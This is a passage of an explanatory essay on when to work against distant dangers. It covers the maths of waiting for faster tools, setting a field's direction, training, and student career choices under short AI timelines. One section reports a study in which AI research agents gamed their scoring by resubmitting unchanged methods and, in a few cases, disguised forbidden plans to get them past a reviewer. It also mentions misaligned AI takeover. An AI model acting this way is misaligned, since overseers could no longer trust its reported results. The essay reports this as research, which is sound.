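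We can't know how well the rules would have worked against a real danger. One precaution was to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that scientists thought couldn't survive outside the laboratory, but it proved hardier than they believed. A precaution that works well against ordinary accidents may also be nearly useless against an existential risk. Grace considers a case in which dangerous organisms escape about once a month and the precautions halve the rate. This would halve the harm if the organisms caused brief stomach aches, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, it would only delay the disaster by about a month.

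Scientists from other fields had been rushing into the subject without knowing how to handle microbes safely. The clearest benefit of the rules was that they forced these scientists to learn, which was useful whether or not the feared danger was real. But Baltimore thought that worry about engineered weapons had probably drawn attention away from natural pathogens, which he still considered more promising as weapons.

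The participants of 1975 had also designed their precautions for the experiments they wanted to do next, and these precautions fitted later uses of the technology less well. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, a web page by an organiser of discussions at a later meeting, explains that the thinking of 1975 treated physical containment as equivalent to safety. That approach does not help with genetically modified crops, which people release on purpose.

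### How the cases came to be chosen

MIRI asked Grace to examine these two episodes because people had cited them as successes and it wanted to know whether the stories were true. Episodes chosen this way are a poor basis for estimating how often early action works. We remember Szilard partly because governments built the bomb. If another physicist had spent the 1930s warning of a weapon that proved impossible, few people today would know his name. Remembered warnings therefore make foresight look better than it was. Early remedies could look less successful than they were, because someone who removed a danger early and quietly might be forgotten.

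Adding more cases would be difficult. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, a lightly researched blog post, lists at least two occasions when scientists called for a pause in their own research until they could meet to discuss it, and a few other possible ones. Neither of Grace's cases reaches the fifteen years she used as her test of early action.

The forecasting studies cover longer periods, up to 33 years, but forecasters did best on subjects that change slowly or follow an established trend. Szilard had no trend to extend in 1933. He reasoned from physics that a chain reaction might be possible, so he saw the danger early but didn't know when or how a bomb could be built. Someone worried about a technology not yet invented is in much the same position. The nuclear specialists of 1997 had an easier task, because they knew what a bomb was and which governments had tried to build one.

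## Waiting for better tools

Someone who foresees a danger perfectly and knows exactly what to do about it may still have a reason to wait. If her tools are improving fast enough, she can start later and still finish sooner, or finish at the same time with less work. For a simple task, such as a long computation, she can calculate how long to wait.

### The waiting formula

Suppose a computation would take time C on the computer someone can afford today, and the speed of new computers at that price doubles every d. If she waits for a time w before buying one, she will have her answer after

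w + C·2^(−w/d)

The first term is the wait and the second is the running time on the faster machine. At first, each month of waiting shortens the run by about C·ln 2/d months (ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69). Waiting makes the computation finish sooner only if this saving is more than one month, so C must be greater than d/ln 2. If computers double in speed every 18 months, C must be more than about 26 months.

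For a longer computation, the best time to buy is when its run time has fallen to T = d/ln 2, which means waiting T·ln(C/T). A computation that would take ten years today should start after about 40 months. It then runs for 26 months and finishes five and a half years from now.

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) derived this rule in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They used Moore's law, which they state as a doubling every 18 months of the computing power available at a given price. In their example, a job that would take 41.2 months if started today is best started after waiting a year. It then takes 26 months, so it finishes 3.25 months earlier than if it had started at once. *Simulations* (2012) applies the same reasoning to scientific computing, but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

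The saving is modest because the job is not much longer than the threshold, and a longer wait would cancel it. With a 40-month job, someone who waits 25 months finishes at about the same time as someone who starts today, but uses her computer for only 15 months. This matters for work on existential risk, which people have to finish before a deadline rather than as early as possible. If they knew the deadline was 40 months away, they could wait 25 months and save most of the work. But if the deadline came even a few months earlier than they expected, they would finish too late.

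### The wait calculation

In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) applied similar reasoning to voyages to the stars. A later, faster ship may overtake a crew that leaves today. If every crew expects this, nobody ever leaves, which Kennedy called an incentive trap. But he showed that if speed grows at a steady rate, one departure date gets travellers there before anyone who leaves earlier or later, so they gain nothing by waiting past it.

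Kennedy's example was a trip to Barnard's Star, about six light years away, with travel speeds growing by 1.4% a year. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, reports Kennedy's result as a total of 712 years, counting from 2006. But Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy as saying that the crew would leave in about 635 years and travel for 145, a total of 780. At 1.4% growth, the formula gives a voyage of about 72 years. If the departure date is right, the total is about 707 years, close to Heller's figure.

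The benefit of waiting depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Heller compared the speed of an 1804 steam locomotive with that of the Voyager 1 probe in 2015, and found that top speeds had grown by about 4.7% a year, doubling every 15 years. At that rate, a crew facing a 100-year voyage should wait 33 years and would arrive 55 years from now. At Kennedy's rate, it should wait 24 years and would arrive only about four years sooner than if it left now. Heller does not claim that the historical growth will continue, and no ship can exceed the speed of light. Kennedy thought it irrational to delay departure in the hope of a breakthrough, and pointed out that leaving earlier may turn out better if growth rates change.

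### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the user buys one computer and keeps it, as a crew must keep its ship. Researchers can usually adopt new tools as they appear, so they can start early without being stuck with slow ones. Suppose a researcher's tools double in speed every 18 months and she always uses the latest. If a task would take ten years with today's tools, she will finish it about 45 months from now if she starts immediately, and about 47 months from now if she waits a year. Her first year of work therefore saves her less than three months, a small gain that is worth having if she has no better use for the year.

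The tools must also improve without the help of the people waiting for them. The Arizona astronomers could take a year off because chip makers would keep improving their chips. Starships would not get faster if everyone who might build one were waiting for a better design.

The case for waiting depends on nothing being lost in the meantime, so the danger must not arrive first. It also depends on the task staying the same size. Suppose the work needed doubles every three years while tools double in speed every 18 months. The time required then halves only every three years, and the project length above which waiting helps rises from 26 months to 52. If the work grows as fast as the tools improve, waiting never helps. This is a particular problem for AI safety, because a more capable AI may be both a better research assistant and harder to control.

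Faster tools do not always bring proportionally better results, either. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found that fields such as computer chess, weather prediction and protein folding needed exponential growth in computing power to improve linearly. The formula should therefore be applied using the rate at which research speeds up, which may be much slower than the rate at which hardware does. The earlier example of a relevance factor assumed that tools would become twice as productive in thirty years. At that pace the threshold is 43 years, so almost nobody could finish sooner by waiting.

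### Leaving work to later AI systems

AI systems that do research could improve the tools much faster than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider a period in which AI systems take over AI research and the world makes a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They set out an argument for working only on alignment now and leaving other preparation until then. In this argument, if superintelligent AI is badly misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, it will take over and no other preparation will have mattered. If it is aligned, it can solve the other problems better than people can.

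MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the case for waiting on some problems. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, searching for new drugs by hand today makes a difference only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, but they want at least a few people to become experts in it.

In other cases they think waiting would be a mistake, because the problem will come before the AI that could solve it. A politician or the head of an AI company might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A more capable system built later could not restore the balance of power if those who had seized power also controlled it.

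Some opportunities will also close early. Governments are now settling laws and norms on autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Other agreements may be possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources to a one-in-five chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share, so the agreement would have to bind the winner, and such agreements are hard to make.

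Institutions also take time that better tools may not save. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and leaders usually hold office for years, so those in power when superintelligence arrives may have gained their positions well before. The leaders will also need background knowledge that they may not be able to acquire in the middle of a crisis. (Other tasks have a minimum duration for technical reasons.)

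Finally, work done now can make AI's help available sooner. People can collect the data needed to train AI for a particular problem, or change the rules that keep civil servants from using the best systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse think getting this help even a few months sooner could be enormously useful when everything is changing so fast.

Most of these exceptions concern power and institutions, so they support early political work more than early technical research. Alignment has the best claim of any technical work to come first, because it determines whether people can trust later AI systems. But people might be able to delegate part of alignment too, since AI systems too weak to be very dangerous could work on making their successors safe.

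This plan depends on whether people can check the results, because faster safety research is little use to someone who cannot tell which of it is right. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) summarises a warning from Bowkis and colleagues that automated research can be dangerous when humans are poor judges of the work, because errors then pass unnoticed.

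### Automated researchers in 2026

Chen and colleagues tested AI agents on alignment problems that are easy to check. They chose ten failures that have public benchmarks, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed ways to train a small model out of the bad behaviour, and tried them. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

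The agents never saw the test questions, and another benchmark was hidden from them altogether. For each of the ten failures, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the team selected for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large and, in nearly all cases, reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the team paid the researchers $150. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat.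 Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

In another experiment, a somewhat weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is close to what people mean when they propose that AI align its successors. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit.

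A monitoring system also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance. In a few cases they tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of the methods the team reported came from these attempts, but more determined cheating might have gone undetected. Two of the team's three members worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. The team did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, and it points out that new or rare failures have no benchmarks for agents to work on.

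*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a harder kind of task. The tasks came from the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built to handle. Agents running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on the conference's scale of one to six.

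They gave the agents' papers a two and a one, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults in their computing environment. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. But within ten hours they dropped the most ambitious ones, after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of trying a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

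Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the submissions. The team acknowledges that some of its core members were known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. The team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw many of the same failures. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model on this work and planned to repeat the study with newer models, so the result may not hold for long.

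Since both teams relied mainly on Opus 4.8, the contrast probably comes from the tasks. Chen and colleagues' agents had a score to improve and could try a method about every half hour, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. This suggests that people should be more willing to leave a problem to later systems once someone has found a reliable way to measure success. Until then, finding the measure is useful early work, though it is hard to do well. When Chen and colleagues' agents trained against only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests.

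How much else people must do before capable systems arrive depends on how long those systems will be available before the danger arrives. Suppose they are available for two years, and each year they do what would take today's researchers five years, for a total of ten years' worth of work. A safety problem that would take today's researchers nine years can wait for these systems. If the problem would take twelve years, people have to complete two years' worth of the work first.

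## Setting the direction of a field

Unlike direct work, course setting is worth most early, because a better direction improves only the work that comes after it. The value of a change of direction is roughly

V = g × L

where g is the average gain in the value of a working year and L is the number of working years still to come. In the earlier example of two equally likely dangers, moving from specialist to general training raised the expected good from 50 units to 70, so g is 0.4. Ord gives the same switch as an example in his essay for the Global Priorities Project: people may be training specialists against one risk when they should be building up more general-purpose labour.

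How much value a delay loses depends on how the workforce changes. Suppose the group of 100 people with thirty years to work finds a direction that makes each working year 20% more valuable. If the group stays the same size, changing direction at the start adds the equivalent of 600 working years, and changing after ten years adds 400, so the delay loses a third of the value. If the group grows by 10% a year, the change adds the equivalent of about 3,290 working years at the start and 2,970 after ten years. The delay loses only 10% of the value, because the group does little of its work in the first decade. Waiting twenty years loses 35%, compared with 67% for the group that doesn't grow.

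Growth also makes looking for a better direction more worthwhile. If all 100 members spent the first year only on that search, they would have to improve later work by 3.4% to make up for the lost year if the group stayed the same size, but by only 0.6% if it grew. In the growing group, one person's year of searching is worth ten later years of work if it improves everything afterwards by 0.06%. The required improvement is small enough to make Ord's guess of a tenfold return plausible, but also too small for anyone to measure.

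Ord describes his own essay as course setting, and the same arithmetic applies to it. An essay that took three months would be worth the time if it improved the growing group's work by one part in 65,000. But g can also be negative, and an essay that made the work worse by the same fraction would do equal harm.

The formula also overstates the value of a change that somebody else would have made later. If others would have found the same direction after ten years, finding it now improves only the first ten years' work. In the growing group, those years account for 10% of the total work.

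### The cost of switching

In a growing field, then, lost labour alone is a weak reason to set its direction early. If doing so is urgent, it is mainly because changing direction gets harder as the field grows.

Suppose each member loses c years of work by switching, perhaps to retrain, and the group grows at a rate r. If ΔN people join during a delay, the delay adds c × ΔN to the cost of switching. The group also forgoes the improvement on its work during the delay, which comes to g × ΔN/r. The added cost of switching is larger when

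c > g/r

If the gain is 20% and the field grows by 10% a year, retraining outweighs the forgone improvement only if each member loses more than two years to it. If retraining takes six months, the forgone improvement matters four times as much. At 40% growth a year, six months of retraining matters as much as the forgone improvement.

Growth of 40% a year is plausible. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, estimates that the number of people working full time on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or 40% a year. The estimate is rough because its author counted staff only at organisations he could find, and a reader thought he had missed dozens of them.

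Some members may also refuse to switch. If everyone would follow a change of direction now but only half would in ten years, waiting until then reduces the value of the change in the growing group from 3,290 working years to about 1,490. Most of this 55% loss comes from the people who do not follow.

Researchers may have good reasons to resist a change in their field's direction. When a field turns to a new method, a specialist who has spent five years learning the old one finds some of that training less useful. Senior researchers built their reputations on the old questions, and they decide whom to hire and which papers to accept. Newcomers learn from reading lists which questions count as serious.

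In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the institute where he and Ord worked, Sandberg (2024) writes that academic funders prefer prestigious research that has a track record and fits clearly within one discipline. In its early years, the institute sometimes did less relevant research to cover its costs.

The institute still managed to change direction while it was small. At first it worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, with only three salaried researchers besides the director. By about 2010, enhancement looked much less important than AI and global catastrophes, so the institute moved most of its effort to those topics. It hired two technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012. Sandberg continued some of the older work. The academic debate on enhancement had meanwhile settled into what he calls "relatively fixed positions", without consensus.

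### Evidence on how fields become fixed

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, tested whether large fields change direction less easily than small ones. They studied 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. The ranking of a subject's 50 most-cited papers changed much more from year to year when the subject produced fewer papers. The estimated correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 at 100,000.

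They also estimated the share of new papers that were disruptive, meaning that later researchers tended to cite them without citing the work those papers had built on. The share fell from 49% at 1,000 papers a year to 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000.

Chu and Evans think readers with too much to read judge new papers by their relation to famous ones, and new ideas that arrive together compete for attention, so none catches on. Veteran researchers cited the famous papers more often as their field grew, and the field's current size affected their citations much more than its size when they joined, so habit cannot be the whole explanation. A field that takes in many young researchers may therefore not become more flexible.

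Fields usually grow as they age, so something other than size could keep the list of famous papers stable. Size had an effect beyond that of time, but in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans describe another explanation that they cannot rule out. A small new field may explore several approaches, settle on a fruitful one, and then grow because of it. A stable list would then be partly a sign of success. The most-cited paper in molecular biology had been the same every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans accept that the field has hardly been stagnant.

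The findings are also hard to apply to a field as small as AI safety. Even with 1,600 members, the group in the example might publish only one or two thousand papers a year, and subjects of that size still changed fairly freely.

A small field can also become fixed because one person dominates it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It compared their subfields with similar ones whose leading figure had lived, 34,218 subfields in all. Most were tiny. On average, people who had never worked with the leading figure published about three papers a year in each.

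After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The increase was largest for highly cited work, with non-collaborators' papers that ended up among the most-cited 1% rising by about 38%. Most of the additional authors came from outside the subfield and took up its main questions, but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

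The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling funding or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on panels that judged US National Institutes of Health grant applications, and another three edited journals. Most of the increase came in subfields that had lost an especially eminent star, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. The increase was smaller where the remaining researchers formed a close-knit group or shared a narrow set of ideas, but those differences could be due to chance.

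This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the citation patterns, because the timing of a death has little to do with the state of a subfield. It also suggests that a dominant figure slows a change of direction but doesn't prevent it, since the 8.6% increase is modest. The newcomers did not publish more overall but moved effort from other subjects. That may be no gain to science as a whole, although someone worried about a particular danger would welcome the extra work on it.

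Some changes meet less resistance. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blogger's comment on Chu and Evans, points out that new tools can spread quickly through a large field if a single laboratory can check that they work. It gives the examples of CRISPR, a method of editing genes, and deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. People working on a distant danger seldom have this advantage, because they cannot yet test a remedy against the danger.

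### The founding of AI governance

Ord recalled in 2026 that he had not known what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they first met ten years earlier. Dafoe had been a Yale professor who studied peace between great powers, according to the Oxford Martin School's short profile *Allan Dafoe*. In an early set of slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe defined the problem as devising the global norms, policies and institutions that would best ensure that people develop and use advanced AI beneficially.

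Accounts differ on when the field began. GovAI, the research organisation Dafoe founded, says it began at Yale in 2016. The Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018) traces Dafoe's Oxford programme to a strategy centre that Bostrom's institute set up in 2015. Sandberg treats 2017 as the decisive year, because the launch of the programme and a first research agenda gave the field "a name, a plan, and a home". In 2018 the programme's researchers published a report on China's AI capabilities and helped write another on malicious uses of AI.

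More than a hundred people a year now take part in GovAI's full-time fellowships. Its alumni have worked in the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and the leading AI companies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of people doing non-technical AI safety work, including governance and advocacy, grew from about 100 in 2022 to about 500 in 2025.

Dafoe chose a direction for the field in 2016, when it had so few members that hardly anyone had to retrain or give up a reputation. Most of those who benefited from the agenda joined later. The founders do not deserve credit for all the later work, because governments would probably have looked for advisers on AI anyway once ChatGPT had made it a public issue. Without the early start, however, they would have found fewer people who had already spent years on the subject. Most of this history comes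 from people who took part in it, and Sandberg warns that his own account is biased and incomplete.

### When to choose a direction

People who set a direction early are nearsighted too, and may commit a field to the wrong one. Much early research on AI safety assumed that a dangerous AI would be an agent, a system that pursues goals of its own. In 2019 Eric Drexler, a researcher at the same Oxford institute, argued that many tasks did not need an agent, and that companies were more likely to develop collections of specialised AI services. Sandberg thinks Drexler's report anticipated many later developments. But by 2026 AI companies were also building agents that could carry out research for days, so dropping the earlier assumption completely would also have been a mistake.

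A field can reduce this risk by pursuing several directions while it is small. Suppose the group of 100 can take one of two directions, equally likely to be right. A year's work is worth one unit in the right direction and half a unit in the wrong one, and everyone will know in ten years which is right. If the whole group commits to one direction now and it turns out to be wrong, only half the members will switch. If the group splits evenly, members on each side will know the other direction well enough that everyone in the wrong one will switch.

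In the growing group, dividing adds about 1,860 units over the last twenty years. The work of the first ten years is worth only about 1,200 units on average, whether the group divides or not. Committing now is therefore better only if concentration makes the early work more than two and a half times as valuable. For a group that stays the same size, an improvement of a third would be enough. Growth reduces the loss from choosing late and increases the loss from an early mistake, because most of the people the choice affects have yet to join.

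The result depends on the members who refuse to switch. If everyone would follow the evidence in either case, dividing the group would gain nothing, and even a small benefit from concentration would be a reason to commit. Concentration can have benefits. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping may help a new field, because results build on one another more easily when researchers share assumptions and methods, though they had no way to test this.

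A field should therefore choose a direction early if it can easily reverse the choice, if waiting will not produce better evidence, or if its members cannot make progress without common standards. It should keep several directions open if the evidence is likely to improve, a committed field would be hard to redirect, and the danger is far enough away for the field to use what it learns.

A field can also agree on a question without agreeing on the answer. Dafoe's definition named a problem but did not recommend a policy. GovAI now studies military uses of AI, its effects on jobs, new regulation, and which existing rules governments should remove. Someone who joined for one of these subjects can move to another without leaving the field.

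Founders can make later changes easier by stepping back. Sandberg says the Oxford institute usually started work on a neglected topic, set research directions, attracted able people, and then let others take the new field forward. GovAI left the university in 2021, when Ben Garfinkel became its director. Dafoe remains on its board but now works at Google DeepMind. If outsiders hesitate to challenge a founder, as the life scientists seem to have done with their stars, a field may be more open to correction once its founder no longer runs its main institution.

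## Building skills and sound organisations

A lasting gain in capacity, like a better direction, improves only the work that comes after it. Someone who learns to work twice as fast thirty years before a danger arrives can use the skill for thirty years. If she learns it ten years before, she gets a third as much from it.

Ord's main examples of self-improvement are formal and informal education and training, but he also includes better time management and political or other influence. An organisation can also improve by becoming more efficient or by lowering its risk of collapsing or losing its ability to grow. Ord counts a gain only if it lasts and needs little upkeep. Skill in statistics qualifies if occasional practice is enough to maintain it, but contacts in government may not, because officials change jobs and someone has to keep meeting the new ones.

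### When training pays

Suppose someone has T years left before the danger. If she trains for s years, doing no direct work in that time, and the training multiplies her output by k, it pays if

k(T − s) > T

This is equivalent to T > ks/(k − 1). Four years of study that double her output are worthwhile if more than eight years remain. If they raise her output by only 25%, more than twenty years must remain.

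Upkeep matters most when the gain from training is modest. Suppose someone trains for four years and then spends a tenth of her working time keeping the skill up. If the skill doubles her output, she breaks even nine years after she starts training, rather than eight. If it raises her output by 25%, she breaks even after 36 years rather than 20. If upkeep takes a fifth of her time, the 25% gain disappears.

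The rule is too strict for someone who can do some direct work while she studies. If she does half her usual work, four years of study that raise her output by 25% make up for the lost work 12 years after she starts, instead of 20. But people also learn on the job. If four years of ordinary work would steadily raise her output by half, a four-year degree that doubles her current output is worthwhile only if she has more than 14 years left when she starts.

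Nearsightedness means she gives up less by training, because the training replaces early work, which is less well aimed. If the relevance factor rises steadily from 0.1 to 1 over thirty years, as in the earlier example, four years of study at the start replace the equivalent of about eight months of work done close to the danger. A 25% gain makes up for that within eight years of her finishing, compared with 16 years if every year of direct work counted equally. This holds only when the danger is distant. If it is five or ten years away, direct work is already better aimed, so she gives up more by studying and has less time to benefit from it.

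### Ben-Porath's model

Economists have a standard model of how people should divide a working life between learning and earning, which comes from Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*. He treats skill as a stock of capital that a person builds with her own time. It decays at a rate δ, money earns interest at a rate r, and her career ends at a known date T. If a unit of skill earns a per year, then acquiring one more unit at time t is worth

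P = a/(r + δ) × [1 − e^(−(r+δ)(T−t))]

This value falls to zero as t approaches T. Ben-Porath also assumes that each unit of learning costs more the faster someone learns. She may therefore study full time at first, then combine work with a shrinking amount of study, and stop learning at T. If her career never ended, she would keep learning at a constant rate after the full-time phase.

Decay has the same effect as interest. Without either, a unit of skill acquired thirty years before the end is worth three times as much as one acquired ten years before. If skill decays by 5% a year, the earlier unit is worth twice as much as the later one, and at 30% a year only about 5% more. So people have little reason to learn early the things they will soon forget or that will soon be out of date. Familiarity with this year's AI models is probably an example.

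Ben-Porath also works out a simpler case, in which skill doesn't decay and learning costs the same at any speed. A person then studies full time before working full time. If her skill grows at a rate b while she studies, and there is no interest, she should switch to work when 1/b years remain, however much she already knows. That means ten years before the end if her skill grows by 10% a year, and four years if it grows by 25%.

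The value of a skill falls as a danger approaches, just as it does when retirement approaches, so in both cases it makes sense to do most of the learning first. But people retire at different times, so a country always has young workers for whom study is worthwhile, whereas a danger arrives for everyone at once. A twenty-year-old and a forty-year-old who face a danger in 15 years have the same time left to use a new skill, and as the date approaches, long courses stop being worthwhile for both.

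Ben-Porath also assumes that the pay for a unit of skill is constant, whereas direct work becomes more valuable as the danger gets closer. If the relevance factor again rises from 0.1 to 1 over thirty years, the person whose skill grows by 10% a year should keep studying until about eight and a half years before the danger, rather than ten. Some skills also remain useful if humanity survives. A good manager can work on the next danger, though a specialist in the last one may have to retrain.

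Two of Ben-Porath's simplifications are harder to keep. He assumes that people know the end date, but the date of a danger is usually unknown, so a long course may finish too late. He also leaves out leisure. *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Input* (Hazan, 2007) adds it to the model and finds that longer lives encourage people to invest in skills only if they also work more over their lifetimes. American men born between 1840 and 1970 did not, so the model cannot explain their schooling by their longer lives. Hazan's result concerns why people study rather than whether studying is worthwhile, but it suggests that T should measure the useful work someone will do, which may not increase with the years they have left.

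### Organisations that last

An organisation can apply the break-even rule to its own efficiency. If better systems take half a year of everyone's time to set up and then raise output by 5%, they increase total output only if more than ten and a half years remain. Reducing the organisation's risk of collapse needs a separate calculation because it protects all later work, including any gains from training and efficiency.

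Suppose an organisation has a 5% chance of failing each year. Its chance of surviving thirty years is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If it immediately reduces the annual risk to 2%, the chance rises to about 55%. If it waits ten years before making the same improvement, the chance is 40%.

For an organisation that stays at 100 people, the lower risk raises the expected total from about 1,570 working years to 2,270, an increase of 45%. It could therefore give up almost a third of its output to get the lower risk and still have a higher expected total. If the organisation grows by 10% a year for as long as it survives, the increase is 79%, because more of its work falls in later decades, when it might no longer exist.

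These figures include no work done after an organisation collapses, but the work often continues. The Oxford institute where Ord wrote his essay closed in 2024, but GovAI, which had left the university three years earlier, carried on. If the members of a failed organisation did half as much work elsewhere, the lower risk of collapse would raise the expected work of the 100 people by only 15%. An organisation can also survive by taking on safe projects that attract funding but do little to reduce existential risk.

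Ord doesn't estimate how much an organisation could lower its risk of failure, and the rates of 5% and 2% are only illustrations. Obvious steps include finding several funders, keeping reserves, and training someone who could replace the director. These require capable managers, who seem to be scarce. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said in an interview recorded in May 2026 that many of the organisations it had surveyed named operations work, such as management, hiring and accounting, as one of the areas where they were most short of staff.

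### Long degrees when AI may arrive soon

With thirty years left, a four-year degree is worthwhile if it raises a person's yearly output by about 15%. With ten years left, the required increase is two-thirds, and with five years left, yearly output must be five times as high. Ord was writing about a danger 25 to 35 years away. In 2025, 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any job a person can do at a computer, because it thought companies could plausibly develop it by 2030. People who share that view disagree about whether students should still take long degrees or spend years building career capital, meaning skills, contacts, credentials and reputation.

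Some students have already left university. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* describes Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and feared that AGI might kill her before she graduated. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The article also quotes Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate, who told *Forbes* that if AI is about to automate someone's career, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career".

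Jurković's remark covers what a student gives up for a degree but not what she gains from it. His end date is also when AI can do the job, which may come before the danger or without any danger. A student can push this date back by choosing her skills carefully. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, Todd recommends skills that AI will be slow to take over, such as social skills and judgement in messy situations, and skills that AI makes more valuable, such as reviewing the code it writes.

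Students can also change what they study without leaving college. *College life with short AGI timelines*, an essay by a recent Harvard graduate, argues that broad and difficult courses make sense before a forty-year career but not before one of less than ten years. A 200-hour course takes up 1% of a ten-year career, so it has to raise later output by about 1% to be worthwhile. For a forty-year career, an increase of about 0.25% is enough. The graduate avoided nearly all time-consuming courses and spent the time on supervised research and part-time work in AI safety, but now regrets not taking more advanced statistics, which the work turned out to require.

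When friends asked about dropping out, the Harvard graduate replied, "Drop out to do what?" A full-time job in AI safety was a good enough answer, but studying alone and looking for work was not, since a student can do both while enrolled. A reply to *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development*, a student's question on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2025, likewise discourages almost everyone from leaving without an excellent alternative. The graduate estimates that over three years about ten students in Boston had dropped out or taken leave because of AGI, while more than a hundred were considering work on AI safety.

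Doctorates take three to seven years, depending on the country. In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an AI safety researcher who quit one in Germany gives several reasons besides length not to do one. Most academic papers have no practical effect. Students lack the computing power and access to models that much important research requires, and may wait months or years to learn whether a project worked. AI companies and safety organisations care more about good work than about degrees, and the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, which study what happens inside AI models, have no graduate degree.

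The same researcher accepts that a doctorate can be the best choice for some people. It lets them try their own ideas and learn which are worth pursuing, is respected in governance, and is necessary for a professorship. A doctoral student may also take a place that would otherwise have gone to someone with no interest in safety, whereas if they joined a safety organisation, they would probably take a job that another safety researcher would have filled. One commenter goes further and advises anyone who wants to do research to take a doctorate if they can get a place, because it is the easiest way to get their work funded.

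Most of this disagreement is about how useful doctoral research is, rather than when AGI will arrive. If a student's research is as useful as the work she would do elsewhere, she gives up nothing by doing the doctorate, and it is worthwhile however soon AGI arrives. If her research is nearly useless, she loses most of those years.

The dates matter more for the choice between working now and building influence over many years. In the May 2026 interview, Todd described three scenarios: AGI arrives between 2028 and 2030, AI begins to automate AI research in the early 2030s, or progress reaches a plateau that could last decades. One argument for planning around the first is that the world would be least prepared for it, so each person's work would have more effect. Anyone who was wrong could usually change plans later. But a student who has just started college can do little by 2029, and Todd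 thinks that someone who has spent ten years rising through a government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. He concludes that young people should generally aim at somewhat later scenarios, while established people, who have less to gain from further preparation, can concentrate on the early one.

*Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* (2026), an essay by a first-year student, puts invented numbers on this choice. Rushing into technical research achieves 5 units if AGI comes soon and 2 if it comes later. Staying in school and building foundations achieves nothing in the first case and 50 units in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, rushing is worth 3.5 units on average and building foundations 25. Rushing is better only for someone at least 91% sure that AGI will come soon.

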